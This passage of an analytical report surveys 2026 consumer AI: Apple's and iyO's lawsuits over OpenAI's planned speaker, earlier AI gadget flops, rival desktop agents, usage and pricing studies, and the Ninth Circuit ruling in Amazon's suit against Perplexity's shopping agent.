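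iyO's newer claims could cost OpenAI more than losing a name before launch. In March 2026 iyO also accused Tan and the other defendants of taking its trade secrets, and it wants a share of the value of the $6.5 billion purchase. MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026) gives iyO's account, in which an iyO manager downloaded 33 secret files shortly before a dinner with Tan in June 2024. These are iyO's allegations, and the April ruling concerned only the name.

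### Apple's lawsuit

Apple sued OpenAI, Tan and another former Apple engineer, Chang Liu, on 10 July 2026. It accused them of using confidential information about its products, suppliers and manufacturing to help OpenAI enter the hardware market.

Apple also complained that more than 400 of its former employees now worked at OpenAI. This is the weakest part of the case, because California lets people leave to work for a competitor. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made this point in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), but added that OpenAI would have a problem if employees had taken documents and the company was using them.

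OpenAI denies this. Its *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages in which Liu's former colleagues asked him for help with files and technical details after he had left Apple. The messages make some of his contact with Apple's information look much less suspicious. They don't show whether he used any of it at OpenAI, and the two sides' forensic experts disagree about what he did with the files.

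The court had mostly sided with Apple by the end of October, though with limits:

- **13 October:** Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some hiring documents and forensic copies of devices. He refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).
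- **14 October:** Davila said he was "highly likely" to order former Apple employees at OpenAI not to use Apple's secrets. The same day, Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, reported that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed material and to copy 14 employees' devices for examination.
- **28 October:** AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported a further order, covering recruitment and employees' use of devices and tools.

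OpenAI in turn alleged that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence to support OpenAI's claims.

The injunction that Davila discussed would stop OpenAI from using Apple's secrets but not ban the speaker. If OpenAI has no such secrets, as it says, complying would have little effect on it. If an Apple secret has already shaped a part or a manufacturing process, OpenAI might have to redo that work. The law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat told Forlini and Herrera that the case would probably "slow, compartmentalize, and reshape" the project without ending it. That seems the most reasonable expectation, and it makes February 2027 look optimistic.

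### Why OpenAI wants a device of its own

ChatGPT already works on phones, so the case for new hardware depends on what a phone app can't do. On an iPhone, Apple decides when an app may use the microphone or camera, which assistant the side button opens and how far one app can control another. OpenAI could build an assistant that starts talking when it sees someone come home, but Apple would not let an ordinary app keep the camera on all day to do this.

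On its own device, OpenAI would set these rules and wouldn't need Apple's or Google's approval for each new feature. The speaker could listen for a request at any time, use its camera to see what the user was talking about and start a conversation without anyone opening an app.

In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level* (2025), Altman presents the device as calmer than the iPhone but just as revolutionary. He has also said it would have an "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". A friend of Ive's told Forlini and Herrera that Ive feels some responsibility for the harm smartphones have done.

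OpenAI also has a commercial reason, which is probably more important. It no longer has a clear lead in language models. Forlini and Herrera explain that a device could keep customers using OpenAI's models even if a competitor's were just as good. The analyst Anshel Sag told them that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" to get more control over the user experience.

But a speaker would give OpenAI only part of this independence. Suppose you ask it, "When is Sam's train getting in?" It can hear the question without Apple's help, but the answer may be in an iMessage on your phone, and Apple has no ordinary connector that would let the speaker read it. If Sam sent an email instead, the speaker could find it through a connector but would then depend on the email provider.

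A phone would solve more of this problem, because people would keep their messages on it and carry it with them. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has reported that OpenAI might make one in which agents replace apps. But a phone would be much harder to sell, since most customers would have to give up their current one.

### Lessons from the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit r1

Other companies have tried to sell new devices for AI. The Humane AI Pin, released in 2024, clipped to the user's clothes and answered spoken questions. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Two former Apple employees founded Humane, which raised $241 million.

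The Verge reported in August 2024 that Humane had shipped only about 10,000 pins and that customers had recently returned more than they bought. Humane had raised about $24,000 for every pin it shipped. HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million in February 2025. The pins lost their main functions at the end of that month because they depended on Humane's servers.

The Rabbit r1, a small handheld device with a screen, cost $199 with no subscription. Rabbit sold around 100,000, ten times as many as Humane shipped, but Forlini and Herrera still count both products as flops. Soon after the launch, Android Authority showed that the r1's software could run on an ordinary Android phone, which made it hard to explain why anyone needed another device.

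Both devices had to compete with the phone their owner was already carrying, which was usually faster and had the owner's contacts, photos and apps. Reviewers also found that both often got things wrong. A lower price helped Rabbit sell more devices, but it didn't solve the main problem of competing with the phone.

OpenAI's speaker has some advantages over the Humane and Rabbit devices. Millions of people already own smart speakers, so OpenAI won't have to persuade them to wear or carry something unfamiliar. ChatGPT is also far better known than Humane or Rabbit was, and voice models have improved a lot since 2024.

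The reported price is a problem, though. By mid-October Apple had introduced HomeView, a smart display with its Siri AI assistant, for $299. OpenAI would be charging at least as much for a device with no screen, and buyers could already talk to ChatGPT on their phones for free. To justify the price, the speaker has to be useful in some way that depends on it always being in the room.

This also makes people nervous. "People wonder if an AI device is recording them or not," Elena Wagenmans told Forlini and Herrera. Wagenmans sells an AI necklace without an always-on mode, so she benefits from this worry, but it is reasonable. Even if the owner of a speaker with a camera agrees to its terms, a visitor probably hasn't read them.

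### Two products for different jobs

Perplexity and OpenAI both want to be the company people go to when they need something from an AI, but their products would do different jobs, at least at first.

If your daughter's school emailed you a PDF form to sign for a trip, Personal Computer could find it in your Downloads folder, fill in the details and prepare a reply for you to approve. It can do this because it works in the software where the form already is.

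If the form is a piece of paper on the kitchen table, Personal Computer can't detect it. A speaker with a camera might pick it up and remind you at breakfast that the deadline is today, though you would still have to sign the form yourself. This assumes the leaks are accurate and that OpenAI chooses to offer such a feature.

OpenAI could eventually connect the two kinds of work, so that you ask the speaker to send the form and an agent on your computer does it. OpenAI already has an agent that can operate a Mac's apps, and it employs OpenClaw's creator. With that connection, the speaker would compete more directly with Perplexity, though it would need the same access to your computer that Personal Computer has.

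Perplexity's closest equivalent to OpenAI's project was Srinivas's idea for a voice gadget, which would have cost less than a sixth of the lowest price in the latest reports about OpenAI's speaker.

### The routes compared

| | Perplexity's software on existing machines | OpenAI's own device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | Software development and cloud computing; the customer supplies the machine | A $6.5 billion purchase and more than 400 staff, then parts, factories and stock |
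| Time to market | 36 days from announcement to release | At least 21 months from the purchase announcement |
| Existing files and apps | Direct access to the folders and apps the user allows | Not announced; probably through connected accounts |
| Dependence | Apple and Nvidia for machines; several companies for models | Parts suppliers and manufacturers; other companies for much of the user's data |
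| If it fails | The customer still has a working computer | OpenAI may have unsold stock, and buyers may have a speaker that no longer works |

OpenAI would have to sell about 18.6 million speakers at $350 each for the revenue to equal the price it paid for io. At a profit of $100 each, it would need to sell 65 million to earn that money back. OpenAI also plans other devices, so the first one doesn't have to cover the whole price. Still, the purchase alone cost more than eight times Perplexity's annualised revenue in August 2026, and Perplexity could not have afforded it.

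**Time to market.** Perplexity had some advantage because it built Personal Computer on an agent it already had, but the gap in timing is too large for that to matter much. By October 2026, Perplexity had also added its three local modes, while OpenAI had not yet delivered its first hardware product.

Apple can hinder both Perplexity and OpenAI. It could restrict the permissions that Personal Computer needs, and it is already suing OpenAI. OpenAI also still relies partly on Apple for distribution, since ChatGPT is built into Siri under a 2024 agreement. Apple says its lawsuit doesn't challenge that agreement, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026).

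Perplexity's agent is a much cheaper project than OpenAI's device, but it matters more to the company behind it. The agent is the main reason investors were discussing a $30 billion valuation for Perplexity, so its failure could seriously harm the company. If OpenAI's speaker fails, OpenAI will still have ChatGPT, and the entire price of io is less than 0.5% of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in October.

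### The best case for each

Perplexity's route lets it find out quickly what people want. If customers ignore a feature, the company can change it in the next update. It doesn't have to decide in 2025 what an AI device should look like in 2027, which is an advantage when models improve every few months. Customers can also try the agent for $20 and cancel if it doesn't help.

If many people pay Perplexity to tidy their folders and answer their messages, Apple can see the demand too and build the same features into macOS, where they won't need a separate app or subscription. Perplexity would then have to offer something better than a free built-in feature, and many Mac users would probably settle for Apple's version.

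OpenAI's best argument for making its own device is that Apple couldn't do this to it there. If people start talking to AI more than they tap on screens, the company that makes the device will choose the default assistant. Apple gained similar power over app makers because people wanted iPhones. Being the first to make such a device could be worth far more than $6.5 billion.

But people bought iPhones because they were useful, before Apple had that power. OpenAI has to make a speaker that people want even though they already own a phone. Apple, Amazon and Google also already sell home speakers with their own assistants. A new device gives OpenAI control only over the customers who buy it and keep using it.

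Using other companies' machines is clearly the better choice for a company of Perplexity's size. Building a device is a reasonable gamble for OpenAI because it can afford to lose the money. The speaker's reported design doesn't yet give most people a convincing reason to buy one, but OpenAI hasn't shown what the speaker can do, and a feature that a phone can't match could change that.

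## Who used always-on agents, and where consumer AI was heading

By autumn 2026, OpenClaw, Cowork and Personal Computer had competition from OpenAI, Google, Manus and Apple. Data that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity had published by then suggests that people used their agents mostly for work, and that very few individuals used them at all.

### The other agents of 2026

**Manus**, a startup that had run its agent entirely in the cloud, released a desktop app on 16 March, five days after Perplexity announced Personal Computer. The app's main feature, My Computer, could organise files and build apps on a Mac or Windows PC. Limited use was free, and paid plans started at $20 a month. Shopifreaks' *Meta's Manus launches desktop app for Mac and Windows* (2026) reports that Meta had bought Manus in December for $2 billion. The Next Web's *Meta's Manus AI agent arrives on your desktop to take on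 OpenClaw* (2026) made the common comparison with OpenClaw.

**OpenAI.** On 16 April OpenAI gave Codex its own cursor on the Mac, so it could click and type in apps while the owner kept working. Codex also became an always-on agent, because it could schedule future work for itself and wake up to continue it, potentially over weeks, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). On 9 July OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app for Mac and Windows and added ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says the desktop version came with every plan, including the free one. On the web and on phones, it began with Pro and institutional plans. In late October OpenAI added access to iCloud Mail and Calendar, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026),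 which also covers the July launch.

Google released a free Gemini app for the Mac worldwide in April, but it mainly answered questions. It became an agent that summer, when Google added Gemini Spark, first for US subscribers to the Ultra plan, which costs $100 to $200 a month. US subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got access to Spark from 16 July, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). By September, Spark could also run errands in Chrome for US subscribers, using their saved passwords and logged-in accounts. It could start a flight booking but needed a person to approve the payment.

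**Apple.** Apple's delayed new version of Siri was reaching its home devices by October. Apple has always included Siri with its devices, so there is no separate subscription to compare. Customers in the European Union did not get the new version with iOS 27, the 2026 iPhone software. The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) reports that the European Commission had rejected all of Apple's proposals, and that Apple blamed demands to give rival assistants the same access to the system.

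### Cloud agents moved to the desktop, and desktop agents to the cloud

These companies started in different places and ended up with similar designs:

| Agent | Where it began | What the company added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity Computer | Cloud, February 2026 | The user's Mac in April; a fully local mode in October |
| Manus | Cloud | Mac and Windows in March |
| Gemini Spark | Cloud | The user's Mac in summer |
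| Claude Cowork | The user's computer, January 2026 | Cloud sessions in July |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | Command line, April 2025 | Mac apps in April 2026; cloud Work sessions in July |

Manus' *Introducing My Computer* explains the company's move onto users' computers by saying that "your most important work happens on your own computer". Spark had also lacked access to local files before its macOS update. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to macOS app for local tasks, automation*, it had worked through a remote browser and a computer in Google's cloud, so it couldn't access a PDF in someone's Downloads folder. Anthropic's Cowork could access the PDF but stopped when the laptop went to sleep.

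When ChatGPT Work launched, tasks started in the cloud didn't appear in the desktop app, and desktop tasks stayed on that computer. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and described it as a failed attempt to clarify the product. OpenAI later synced cloud conversations across devices, but local ones still stayed on the computer where they began (OpenAI, 2026).

Google planned to connect the two differently. Its *Gemini Spark updates* gives the example of a user away from home who asks Spark to find a sales report on their Mac, pull out the total revenue and email it to them. Anthropic had offered almost the same thing with Dispatch in March and closed it to new users by the end of October.

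Thurrott's *Google's Gemini Spark AI Agent is Now Available on macOS* compared Spark with Personal Computer and OpenClaw. By then, companies with far more customers were offering, at the same $20 price, agents that could work on a Mac's files, so this ability no longer set Perplexity apart.

### What people asked the agents to do

The largest study of Cowork is Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026). An automated system sorted 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May into 20 kinds of work. The sessions came from more than 600,000 organisations, and no person read them individually. The largest categories were:

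| Kind of work | Share of Cowork sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |

The business processes category includes reconciling spreadsheets, building checklists for new employees and combining scattered updates into one report. Anthropic calls this "the work around the work" because many jobs involve it but few people were hired to do it. The category is so large partly because it also includes most marketing, finance and HR tasks, which had no categories of their own.

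Collab365's *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of Cowork use was not software development. That is correct for the software category alone, but adding DevOps, which covers running servers and software systems, brings technical work to nearly 16 per cent.

Only about 5 per cent of sessions were personal, including hobbies and companionship-style conversations. But the sample covered organisations and left out individuals, so we can't infer from it how Pro subscribers used Cowork at home or whether it was a consumer product. Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so busy hours are underrepresented and we can't use the results to work out how many people used Cowork.

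*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a June 2026 paper from researchers at Perplexity and Harvard Business School, used a language model to classify 100,000 randomly chosen requests to Perplexity Computer from its first three months. It reports that research and analysis made up 25.8 per cent of requests, and creating documents and other files made up 18.6 per cent. About 5 per cent were just questions about what the agent could do.

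The most common subjects were software and IT (13.8 per cent), finance and investing (10.8 per cent) and marketing and sales (7.6 per cent). The classification doesn't separate work from private use, so someone asking about investments could be a fund manager or a person with a pension.

People used Perplexity's earlier browser agent for a broader range of tasks. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examined the agent in Comet. According to a later OpenAI paper's summary, the study found that people used it for shopping, media and travel as well as productivity and learning. This may be because people are used to shopping in a browser, while a $200 agent that makes spreadsheets attracts people who need them.

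All of these studies come from companies describing their own products. *How are AI agents used* (2026) instead examines 177,000 tools built for agents. The tools show what agents have been equipped to do, but counting them can't show whether office workers or families are using them.

### Few agents ran all day

People who have an agent that can run around the clock don't necessarily use it that way. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* compared Computer with Perplexity's search engine using 10,000 cases in which the same person had typed almost exactly the same request into both. The median Computer session involved nine minutes of machine work. The average was 26 minutes, because a minority ran much longer.

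Only 7.9 per cent of these Computer sessions used a connector to an outside service such as email. This probably understates how often people connected their accounts. People wouldn't ask a search engine to sort their inbox, so the matched sample contains few such requests.

The best evidence on continuous use comes from OpenAI's own staff, who had unlimited access to Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, so most didn't keep an agent busy all day. The heaviest 1 per cent averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. Outside the company, the median user ran Codex only now and then.

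People gave Codex bigger jobs over time. The share of its individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent by May. A language model estimated the hours, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data, but those choices alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

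### How many people used them, and how many paid

Johnston and colleagues also give the clearest measure of adoption. In the 28 days before 11 June, fewer than 1 per cent of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of people with business accounts. The few individuals who did use Codex used it so heavily that it produced 16.5 per cent of all the text individual users generated across the two products.

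The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June, when OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put it above 5 million. The same article said that about 20 per cent of users were knowledge workers rather than developers. In April, MacStories' *OpenAI Unveils Codex "Superapp" Update* had reported that half of Codex's users gave it non-coding tasks. Both figures could be right, because a developer who once asks Codex for a slide deck counts towards the half but not the 20 per cent.

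These figures predate ChatGPT Work. After July, people could use the agent in the ordinary ChatGPT desktop app without looking for a coding tool, so the share is probably higher now.

Use of Perplexity Computer also grew quickly. After three months, users had made 84 times as many requests in total as in the first week. At a constant rate, the total would have been about 13 times the first week's, so the average week had more than six times as many requests as the first. But only Max subscribers had access during the first week, so some of the growth came from adding Pro subscribers.

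None of these studies reports how many people paid for an agent, but Perplexity's revenue gives a rough upper limit. At $240 a year for Pro, its annualised revenue of $500 million in April would equal about 2.1 million subscriptions, or 2.5 million at the cheaper annual rate. The number of full-price subscribers must have been lower, because business contracts, Max plans and credits accounted for some of the revenue. Sacra's *Perplexity Targets Prosumer Work Against Claude* puts Perplexity's audience at roughly 100 million people a month, so roughly 2 per cent at most were paying full price, and not all of them used the agent.

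### From advertising to credits

Perplexity had tried to make money from that audience through ads as well as subscriptions, but it gave up on ads by February 2026, the month it launched Computer. Sacra explains that 100 million users were too few to compete for advertisers with ChatGPT, which had about 1 billion, and Google, which had about 4 billion. A customer who ran an agent all day could be worth far more than a casual searcher.

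Advertising is also a poor fit for agents. A person comparing insurance prices might click on an ad, but if an agent does the comparison, nobody sees the page. Users would have good reason to doubt recommendations from an agent paid by advertisers.

Perplexity needed a new source of growth. According to Asplund, its revenue grew by roughly 30 per cent a month until mid-2025, then by less than 10 per cent in the second half of the year. The company also cut the $20 plan from unlimited searches to 200 a day and 20 of its longer Deep Research reports a month, which pushed heavy users towards the $200 plan.

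Perplexity's usage data helps explain why it added credits instead of charging a flat rate. In the matched comparison, most search sessions took 10 to 30 seconds of computing, while Computer sessions ranged from about five minutes to more than an hour. A flat price works when customers cost about the same to serve. If Perplexity charged one for its agent, a subscriber who asks for one summary a week would subsidize another who builds dashboards every night.

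OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same problem but showed users less of how their usage was metered. OpenAI says that complex ChatGPT Work tasks use more of a plan's allowance, and it lets businesses set spending limits. Anthropic's subscribers have to wait or pay extra when they use up their allowance. The three companies' pricing became more alike in November, when Perplexity gave Pro subscribers a weekly allowance. In all three cases, a monthly fee covers some work, and subscribers pay extra or wait to do more.

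This is better for customers than pure credits because they can try an unfamiliar task without watching the bill. Still, people will ask Google a pointless question because it is free, but they may hesitate to ask an agent if the question could use up the day's allowance.

### Why more people didn't use them

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* includes a simple economic model that helps explain why these agents caught on at work first. Getting something done has a fixed cost and a cost for each step. With a chatbot, the fixed cost is small because you just type a question, but you then do most of the steps yourself. With an agent, you have to describe the job properly and check the result, but each step costs you less. The agent is worth using when the number of steps is greater than:

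**s\* = (f_agent − f_chat) / (m_chat − m_agent)**

Here f is the fixed time and m is the time per step. Suppose briefing and checking an agent takes 10 minutes, asking a chatbot takes one, and each step takes you three minutes with the chatbot and half a minute with the agent. Then s\* is 9 divided by 2.5, or 3.6, so the agent saves time only on jobs with four or more steps.

A monthly expense report easily passes that test, but checking when the pharmacy closes doesn't. Planning a holiday does pass, but most people do it once or twice a year, so they get little practice at explaining to an agent what they want. The model assumes without proof that using an agent takes time and effort, but this fits Gioino's experience that some files were quicker to find by hand.

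Unreliable results increase the fixed effort of using an agent, because the user has to check more carefully. Perplexity found clear dissatisfaction in the user's next message after 1.3 per cent of Computer requests, compared with 2.9 per cent for search. That measure misses people who fix a flawed spreadsheet themselves without complaining. The paper's headline saving, from 269 minutes to 36 per task, depends on estimates of how long people would have taken without the agent. These estimates were partly checked through interviews with 25 active users, who were probably more enthusiastic than people who had tried the agent and given up.

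Trust was another obstacle. Computer paused for the user in 38 per cent of the matched sessions, and 24 per cent included a request for approval. Each pause can stall a job while the user is away. Users stopped only 3.7 per cent of Computer sessions, about the same share as for search sessions. The paper takes this as a sign of trust, though it could also mean that people had stopped watching.

Many people couldn't get some of these agents even if they were willing to pay. The Next Web reported that, as of September, Google didn't offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK and hadn't said why. Google's consumer features are among the most practical, including grocery orders through Instacart and restaurant bookings through OpenTable. Europeans paid the same subscription prices but didn't get these features.

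### Amazon against Perplexity

Online stores can refuse to let even reliable AI agents shop. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a short label that identifies the software. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its agent.

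Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and later restarted it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

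Customers had asked the agent to use their password-protected Amazon accounts, but Amazon had refused it access, so the dispute was over whose permission counted. On 9 March 2026, two days before Perplexity announced Personal Computer, a district judge sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction. According to the reasoning described in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the customers' permission did not matter. The appeals court paused the injunction while it considered the case.

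On 4 August the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says this was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the CFAA to AI agents. The judges examined how Comet worked. It took screenshots of the user's browser, sent them to Perplexity's servers and received instructions about where to go next, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with Perplexity's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

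This was a significant but narrow win for Perplexity. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and did not set broader rules for agents. The case went back to the lower court, and Amazon said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps.

The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to make its site work for agents. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* is right to say only "harder", because a shop might still try technical barriers or argue that an agent broke its terms of service.

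Where an agent runs could matter in future cases. Personal Computer controls Comet on the user's Mac, much like the arrangement the court considered. A cloud agent that logs in from a browser on its company's servers looks more like the company accessing the shop, and a court might treat it differently. If so, keeping some of the agent on the user's machine would have legal as well as practical advantages.

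### Three forecasts for consumer AI

OpenAI's forecast is the most ambitious. The company wants people to do everything through one app, where they would tell ChatGPT what they want and stop caring which program does it. MacStories described the April version of Codex as the start of that "superapp". Putting the agent in the free desktop app was a good way to test the forecast, because people didn't have to pay or install anything new. Fewer than 1 per cent of individuals were using Codex in June, which is the main evidence against the forecast, but that was a month before the test began.

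The usage data fits a second forecast better, in which agents remain mainly tools for professionals. Office workers have long, repetitive jobs to delegate, and their employers can pay. Perplexity bet on these customers when it moved from ads to credits. This reading could be wrong because early users rarely represent later ones. Companies designed and advertised most of these agents for office work, so the first customers were unlikely to use them mainly for hobbies.

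The third possibility is that agents become part of the operating system. Apple could build one into macOS that does what Perplexity's does on the Mac, and Google could do the same with Android and Chrome. Most people would probably use whatever agent came with their phone for an errand such as moving a dentist's appointment.

European regulators could limit that advantage. Under a settlement with the European Commission, Google must let rival assistants on Android reach comparable functionality by July 2027. Apple objects to similar demands so strongly that it decided to withhold the new Siri. If rivals get equal access, an agent built into the phone would still be convenient, but Perplexity could compete with it on quality.

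The most likely result combines the second and third forecasts, with professionals paying for agents that handle long jobs and everyone else getting simpler ones with their devices. That would be a problem for Perplexity's $20 plan, which is expensive for occasional errands and too limited for heavy work. OpenAI has the best chance of proving this prediction wrong, because ChatGPT already has about a billion users. The best measure will be how many people on free accounts use ChatGPT Work every week for something other than their job.
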